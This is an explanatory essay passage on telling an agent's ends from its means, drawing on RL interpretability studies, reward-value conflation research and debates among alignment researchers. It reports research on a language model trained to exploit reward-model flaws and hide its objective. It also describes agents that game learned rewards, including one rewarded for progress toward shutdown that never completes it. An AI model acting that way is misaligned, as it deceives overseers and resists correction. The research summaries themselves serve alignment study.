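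In another experiment, they measured how the presence of cheese changes the network's activations and subtracted that difference. This made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, and often had the same effect as preventing it from detecting the cheese at that location. Adding the difference a second time didn't make the network go to the cheese more often. If the edit had controlled how much the network valued cheese, we might expect it to work in both directions. These results also fit better with the edit changing something like a belief about where the cheese is.

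In this maze, the cheese is still a good candidate for an end because the game stops when the agent reaches it, so it can't be a step towards anything later. That argument comes from the rules of the environment and would hold even if nobody had found the channels. To go further, an experimenter would need something like Kenton and colleagues' test for ends.

### Choosing the goal from a list

All these researchers knew the agents' rewards and could design tests around them. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested how well people do without that knowledge. They trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and the ghosts that these make vulnerable, one for staying alive, and one for losing a life quickly. They recruited 100 people online, showed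 them a moment from a game with an explanation of the agent's decision, and asked which of the four goals the agent had.

Each person saw four kinds of explanation and answered four questions about each. Guessing would give 25% correct answers.

| Explanation | What people saw | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar example | A video of what the agent did after a similar moment in training | 53.0% |
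| Reward forecast | A description and chart of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Next action | A sentence describing the agent's next move | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | A picture highlighting what most influenced the next move | 22.5% |

The video was the only explanation that helped people identify every goal clearly more often than guessing would. Even with the video, people often mistook the agent that ate dots for the one that hunted ghosts, since an agent clearing the maze also runs into energy pills. The reward forecast helped mainly with the agent that tried to lose a life, which people identified 50.5% of the time. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could recognize it by the sign. For the other three goals, people did little better than chance, although the forecast contained direct information about the reward.

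Of the four, the saliency maps are the closest to a list of the concepts a network uses. With these maps, the answer people chose most often was wrong for every goal. An agent that eats ghosts and one that avoids them both have to track where the ghosts are, so we can't distinguish them by seeing a ghost highlighted. Similarly, we can't identify a chess network's objective by finding that it represents material.

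People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. When shown the description of the next action, those who felt very confident were correct in 20.8% of cases, less often than if they had guessed. Towers and colleagues acknowledge that several participants found the explanations or the task confusing, and that the agents sometimes pursued their own goals badly. Experts with more time, and with more than one moment to look at, might do considerably better. However, the participants only had to choose from four options, one of which was always correct, and no such list exists when the objective is unknown.

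Audits of language models have come closer to that situation. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to give whatever answers reward models (the programs that grade answers during training) rate too highly, and to hide that it did so. Four teams then looked for a hidden objective without knowing what it was. Three teams, which had access to the model's weights and training data, found it using methods that included searching the data, questioning the model and examining its activations. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and failed. The three successes show that people can sometimes recover an objective nobody has described to them, but the training data included documents that discussed the reward models' flaws in plain English, whereas the records of AlphaZero's self-play contain only positions, moves and results.

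## What goes wrong if a means is taken for an end, and is the line always sharp?

Mistaking a means for an end leads an observer to describe an agent wrongly, but when a developer makes the mistake in writing a reward, it changes the agent itself. Marklund and colleagues built a small example in which the developer's mistake leads to the worst behaviour available. The mistake might seem harmless in chess, because rewarding a program for reaching good positions encourages it to do what a strong player does on the way to winning.

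### A blend of reward and value

Call the true reward r and the reward that the agent actually receives r̂. Marklund and colleagues say that r̂ conflates reward and value if it is a blend of the two:

r̂ = (1 − β) r + β V

V is the value function under optimal play. The degree of conflation, β, lies between 0 and 1. At β = 0 the agent receives the true reward, and at β = 1 it receives each state's value as if that were the reward. Under this definition, multiplying r̂ by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change β.

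The tasks in the paper never end, so the total reward has no limit. To get a finite V, Marklund and colleagues subtract the best achievable average reward from each step's reward before adding the results. Only the differences in V between states matter, and they measure how much better it is to start in one state than in another.

### Three states and a trap

Their example has three states and two actions:

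| State | Reward | If the agent chooses "move" | If the agent chooses "stay" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common state | 0 | Reaches the instrumental goal with probability ε, otherwise remains | Remains |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Goes to the terminal goal | Remains |
| Terminal goal | M | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

Let M be 20 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves waits an average of 100 steps in the common state, then spends one step in each of the other two. A full cycle takes 102 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible average. The worst is −1 per step, which an agent gets by going to the instrumental goal and staying there.

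Suppose the developer credits the agent with 1 instead of −1 at the instrumental goal, because reaching it is a sign of progress. Going round the cycle then appears to earn 21/102, or about 0.21, per step, while staying at the instrumental goal appears to earn 1. The agent stays, and its true reward is −1 at every step from then on.

To see how little conflation this takes, we need the values. If we set the value of the common state to 0, the instrumental goal is worth 18.63 and the terminal goal 19.81. The two goals have very different rewards but similar values, because an agent at the instrumental goal is one step from collecting 20, while an agent in the common state probably has a long wait. Blending these values with the rewards gives:

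| β | Pay at the instrumental goal | Pay at the terminal goal | Average pay for the cycle | Average pay for staying | What the agent does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1 | 20 | 0.19 | −1 | Goes round |
| 0.05 | −0.02 | 19.99 | 0.20 | −0.02 | Goes round |
| 0.10 | 0.96 | 19.98 | 0.21 | 0.96 | Stays |
| 1 | 18.63 | 19.81 | 0.38 | 18.63 | Stays |

The behaviour switches abruptly from the best possible to the worst possible when β, the degree of conflation, passes about 0.061. For small ε, the switch comes at roughly 1/M + ε, so a β of about 0.002 is enough when M = 1,000 and ε = 0.001. The paper's main theorem is that however small the degree of conflation, a large enough M and a small enough ε will trap the agent.

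Raising the reward for the terminal goal therefore makes the problem worse. A larger terminal reward makes the step before the goal more valuable, and the agent can collect that value at every step, while it can collect the terminal reward only about once in a hundred steps. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it rewards changes in a state's potential, so an agent that stays where it is gets nothing extra.

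Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever high-reward states are hard to revisit and the agent can occupy states with high value but low reward as often as it likes. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they say real rewards are unlikely to be an exact blend of r and V. The example proves that slightly conflating reward and value can be disastrous, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

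### How value gets into a reward

Marklund and colleagues are less concerned with rewards for progress that developers write by hand than with rewards that a program learns from people's choices. In the standard method, a person sees two short fragments of behaviour and picks the better one. The program assumes that the choice depends only on the rewards inside each fragment:

P(first chosen) = σ(reward in first − reward in second)

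Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any difference into a probability. But people also care about where a fragment leads, just as someone choosing between two cars thinks about how well each will age. If they add the value of the last state to the rewards before it, their choices contain forecasts that the program treats as rewards.

In the made-up chess ending, for example, White can capture a rook from position A and reach a position with an expected result of 0.72, or play a quiet move that leads to a draw. Neither move ends the game, so neither earns a reward. Someone who judges moves by their expected results picks the capture with probability σ(0.72), or 67%. The program is written as if this preference reflected reward alone, so it assigns 0.72 more reward to reaching the position after the capture than to playing the quiet move.

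Marklund and colleagues prove that the learned reward equals V plus a constant (β = 1) if the program has unlimited data, every comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and chains of such comparisons connect all the states. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, the resulting agent gets stuck for any M above about 1.01. With longer fragments, the program learns a mixture of reward and value. The researchers expect the same outcome in that case but do not prove it.

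Skalse and colleagues' results on comparing fragments don't cover this case, since they assume that the person judges only the rewards within each fragment. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) describes a possible remedy, which is to assume that people judge a fragment by its rewards plus the value of its last state, and to learn both the reward and value functions from their choices. This at least lets the program represent the forecasts separately from the rewards, though Marklund and colleagues doubt that any method will separate the two perfectly.

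Another option is to reward each action according to how it compares with the best one available, a quantity called its advantage. The best action then earns a reward of 0, and staying at the instrumental goal earns about −1.19 per step. Marklund and colleagues report that Knox and colleagues (2024) proved this leaves the best behaviour unchanged, but found that agents did badly in several tasks when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

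At least one agent has gotten stuck in practice. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on a reward learned partly from human choices, and it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues explain this as conflating a means with an end. In their account, the agent could keep collecting the learned reward for being near the key, while finishing the level would have ended that reward.

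### A program that puts off checkmate

Even in chess, a developer could take a means for an end by deciding that one reward per game is too little and rewarding the program with AlphaZero's value estimate after every move. The mistake should be easy to avoid, because the reward in chess is easy to write down. Van Roy uses chess as the example of a game where the ends are clear.

Suppose the program is playing White and can give checkmate at once, and every waiting move leaves a position with a value estimate of 0.95. Checkmate gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. Waiting for 40 moves gives a total reward of 38, and if the mate is still there, the program can then add another 1. If games had no length limit, it would never give mate. Under the actual rules, either player can claim a draw after a position occurs three times or after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.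 The program would therefore vary its waiting moves, push a pawn when the 50-move limit came close, and give mate only when it had run out of ways to wait.

The estimate stays high throughout because it predicts the results of the program that trained it, and that program would go on to win. If training continued on the new program's games, wins from positions like this would take more moves, but the positions would keep their high value as long as the program eventually gave mate.

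The losing side behaves just as strangely. If its value estimate is −0.9, defending for ten more moves adds up to −9, while getting mated immediately gives −1. A program with no real hope of recovery would therefore allow the mate. If the developer measured value from 0 to 1 instead, the losing side would also try to prolong the game. Adding a constant makes no difference in the endless tasks of Marklund and colleagues, but it does in games whose length the players can affect.

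Confusing the means with the end even slightly is enough to cause trouble here too. With β at 0.01, each waiting move adds about 0.01 to the program's reward, so the program will put off a forced mate whenever the risk of spoiling it is below roughly 1% per move. A program rewarded only for results may also delay, as the Hex program did, but it gains nothing by waiting. It should therefore give mate at once if it can detect any risk in waiting.

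AlphaZero avoids the double-counting that Arbital warns about because its search averages value estimates instead of adding them up along a line of play.

Marklund and colleagues describe a similar problem for a system whose users want it to shut down. If the system is rewarded for steps towards shutting down, it has an incentive to keep taking such steps and never finish, because reaching the goal, like reaching checkmate, ends all further reward.

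### The case for a difference in kind

All of this assumes that we can tell whether something is a reward or a value. Developers can, because they write the reward. But people who study goals disagree about whether a trained system keeps the two apart.

Means don't appear in the simplest planner that Yudkowsky describes in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, because every action leads straight to an outcome. Instrumental value arises only when events lead to other events in a regular way. If state B usually leads to C, regardless of how B was reached, a planner whose goal is C can save work by looking for ways to reach B.

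On this account, instrumental value is a shortcut in a calculation, and a good planner drops it when the means no longer leads to the end. Someone who wants chocolate needs to get into the car to drive to the shop, but wouldn't tear off the door with a steam shovel to get in. If they hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the shop's chocolate, the drive, the car and the keys all lose their instrumental value. The person still wants chocolate, and orders a chocolate pizza instead.

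John Wentworth and David Lorell, two AI alignment researchers, argued in 2025 that means also differ from ends because someone pursuing a means has to preserve the other means to the same end. Someone whose only end is to bake a cake doesn't care if the oven melts afterwards. But if they have no cocoa powder, getting some is a means, and it comes with the unstated conditions that they don't break the eggs on the way to the shop or wreck the oven. Wentworth and Lorell hope that developers could build safer AI systems whose goals all carry such conditions and that have no final end.

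For chess, this suggests looking at what a program will put at risk to capture a rook. If the capture is a means to winning, the program should decline it when it would expose the king to a mating attack. Declining is only weak evidence, though, because a program that pursues captures as an end also needs its king to survive to make more captures. The two programs would differ mainly at the last worthwhile capture, after which a program that pursues only captures no longer needs its king.

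One commenter objects that the cooks in Wentworth and Lorell's longer example, who work in the same restaurant, are considerate because they share an end. By this argument, any two agents that knew they had the same end would coordinate, whether or not their immediate goals were means. This seems right, and it applies to chess too. The king is protected because king safety and the rook both serve the win.

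### The case that strategies harden

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks the distinction between means and ends is confused, and he argues this with an analogy from evolution. We could sort genes into instrumental ones, which help an organism reproduce, and terminal ones, which evolution passes on for their own sake. Genes for chlorophyll in plants hardly ever change, so we might call them terminal. We could then correctly "predict" that other genes will evolve in whatever ways help to pass on the chlorophyll genes.

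But evolution doesn't favor chlorophyll for its own sake. The genes for it came early, and so many later genes work only in combination with them that evolution can hardly replace them without breaking something else. Ngo thinks human values develop in much the same way. People start with a few early values and find strategies for satisfying them. Those strategies become entrenched and lead to further strategies. We can describe the result by asking which goals have power over which others and which would be easiest to replace, without dividing them into ends and means.

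Some means do seem to become ends by design. Marklund and colleagues mention research on evolved reward functions, which often reward means as well as ends because this speeds up learning. Biologists use the same idea to explain why animals want food and play, which help spread their genes only indirectly. Yudkowsky argues that an ideal planner wouldn't need to value means for their own sake. If it cared only about spreading its genes, it would eat because it could work out that it would otherwise starve, much as people open car doors without valuing open car doors. The two accounts are compatible if animals, unlike ideal planners, can't always work out the consequences of eating.

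Several replies to Ngo defend a weaker version of the distinction between means and ends. One compares a mind to a company whose founders hire people, who then hire others. The employees stand for subgoals. Those that stop helping usually get fired, but some are hard to fire, and sometimes the staff end up pushing the founders around. On this view, the distinction is still useful even though a means can become hard to remove, because the founders would presumably prevent such a takeover if they could do so without any downside.

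Another reply is that wanting something as a means depends on a belief about what it leads to. Someone who eats spinach for their health will stop if they learn that it isn't healthy, and if the belief was false all along, eating spinach was a mistake. Someone who eats chocolate for its taste needs no such belief. A further objection is that hardening predicts too much, since many people do a job for the money for decades without growing to love it. Others love an activity the first time they try it, before it could have served as a means to anything.

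The objection about jobs is a good one against the claim that every strategy hardens into an end, but a weak one against the claim that some do, which Yudkowsky nearly concedes. He writes that human brains don't clearly mark which moral beliefs are about ends and which are about means, and that we probably don't store the history of how our values arose. An ideal planner separates ends from means sharply, but people have to reconstruct the distinction by asking themselves what they would do in hypothetical cases.

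The same thing can be both a means and an end without blurring the line between them. The University of Hong Kong's philosophy teaching page *Intrinsic values* defines the two kinds of value in a way that allows this. KataGo's search, for example, rewards points directly, and points also decide who wins. The two contributions remain separate because Wu wrote them as separate terms. The line is harder to draw in a system that has merged them into one number.

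### What a value network keeps

A value network gives the position after the rook capture a single value, 0.72. This number doesn't show how much of the value comes from the material, or whether the material matters because it leads to mate. A network that forecast the result plus a bonus for the final lead could also output 0.72, with a lower expected result and the bonus making up the difference.

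The training code keeps reward (z) and value (v) separate. The network has only v, so it looks much more like the human brain in Yudkowsky's essay than like the ideal planner. A planner that stored the link from material to winning as a separate belief could revise that belief, and the value of every capture would change with it. A value network has no separate belief to revise, so its weights have to be adjusted through training on new games until its forecasts are right again.

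In a related online discussion, one commenter gives the example of a Go player's sense that a move is elegant. Elegance feels worth pursuing for its own sake, but the player's sense of it changes with experience if elegant moves keep losing. The commenter tentatively suggests that goals of this kind may be more basic than fixed ends combined with changeable beliefs, and more likely to appear in AI systems. The network's v is similar in that it assigns a number to a position without reference to any further purpose, and training revises that number when it doesn't match the results.

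### When the winning condition changes

Suppose that we take a trained network, change the winning condition so that extra material now tends to lose, and continue training. The two views suggest different outcomes:

| | If means stay tied to their end | If early strategies harden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any new training | The network's values stay the same | The network's values stay the same |
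| During training | Material's weight changes as fast as the new results allow | Material changes late, because it came first and later features rely on it |
| After long training | The network treats material like one trained from scratch on the new condition | Traces of the old treatment may remain, with corrections built around them |

The simplest network, v = w × m, supports the left-hand column. If the side that is a piece up goes from winning 80% of games to losing 80%, the best weight on the material difference m goes from 0.6 to −0.6. If each training step moves the weight a tenth of the remaining distance to −0.6, the weight turns negative after 7 steps and reaches −0.59 after 50. Training can replace the old weight completely because no other part of the network depends on it.

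With one more layer, one weight, b, turns the material difference m into an internal feature, and another, a, carries that feature to the output, so that v = a × b × m. The weights start at a = 0.80 and b = 0.75, which again multiply to 0.6, and the step size is the same. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other, so both change more slowly as they shrink. Their product takes about 24 steps to turn negative instead of 7. If the two weights start exactly equal, they shrink together towards 0 and their product never turns negative.

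So a dependence between just two weights can delay a change, and in a special case prevent it, even though the training signal is the same. This gives Ngo's picture limited support. Exact equality is rare, and any small difference between the weights lets the network eventually reach −0.6. A large network also has many other routes from the board to the output, so it could leave its old material feature unchanged and learn a new one.

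McGrath and colleagues found that material began to contribute to AlphaZero's value estimate before king safety did. If the hardening view is right and later features build on earlier ones, material should change more slowly than king safety after a new winning condition makes both harmful. If the order of learning doesn't matter, the speed of change should depend on how wrong each feature has become and how often it comes up in the new games.

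The experiments with chess variants can't settle this because Tomašev and colleagues trained every network from scratch. A suitable test would be to train a network on classical chess, train it further under the new condition, and compare it with a network trained only under that condition. Any lasting difference in how the two treat material would come from their training history, since both would have the same reward.

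Even a lasting difference would not by itself make material an end. The rats that kept pressing a lever for unwanted food may have been relying on stored values, and a network that overrates material may simply be slow to learn that material now loses. To find out, we would have to compare the network's value estimates with its moves. If v still rates captures highly, the network has an outdated forecast. If v correctly predicts that a capture loses but the network's move probabilities still favour it, the preference for captures no longer depends on the forecast that once justified it. Ngo would say that the preference has hardened. We could then call it an end if the network will take unfamiliar routes to a capture, or a habit if it only repeats the old ones.
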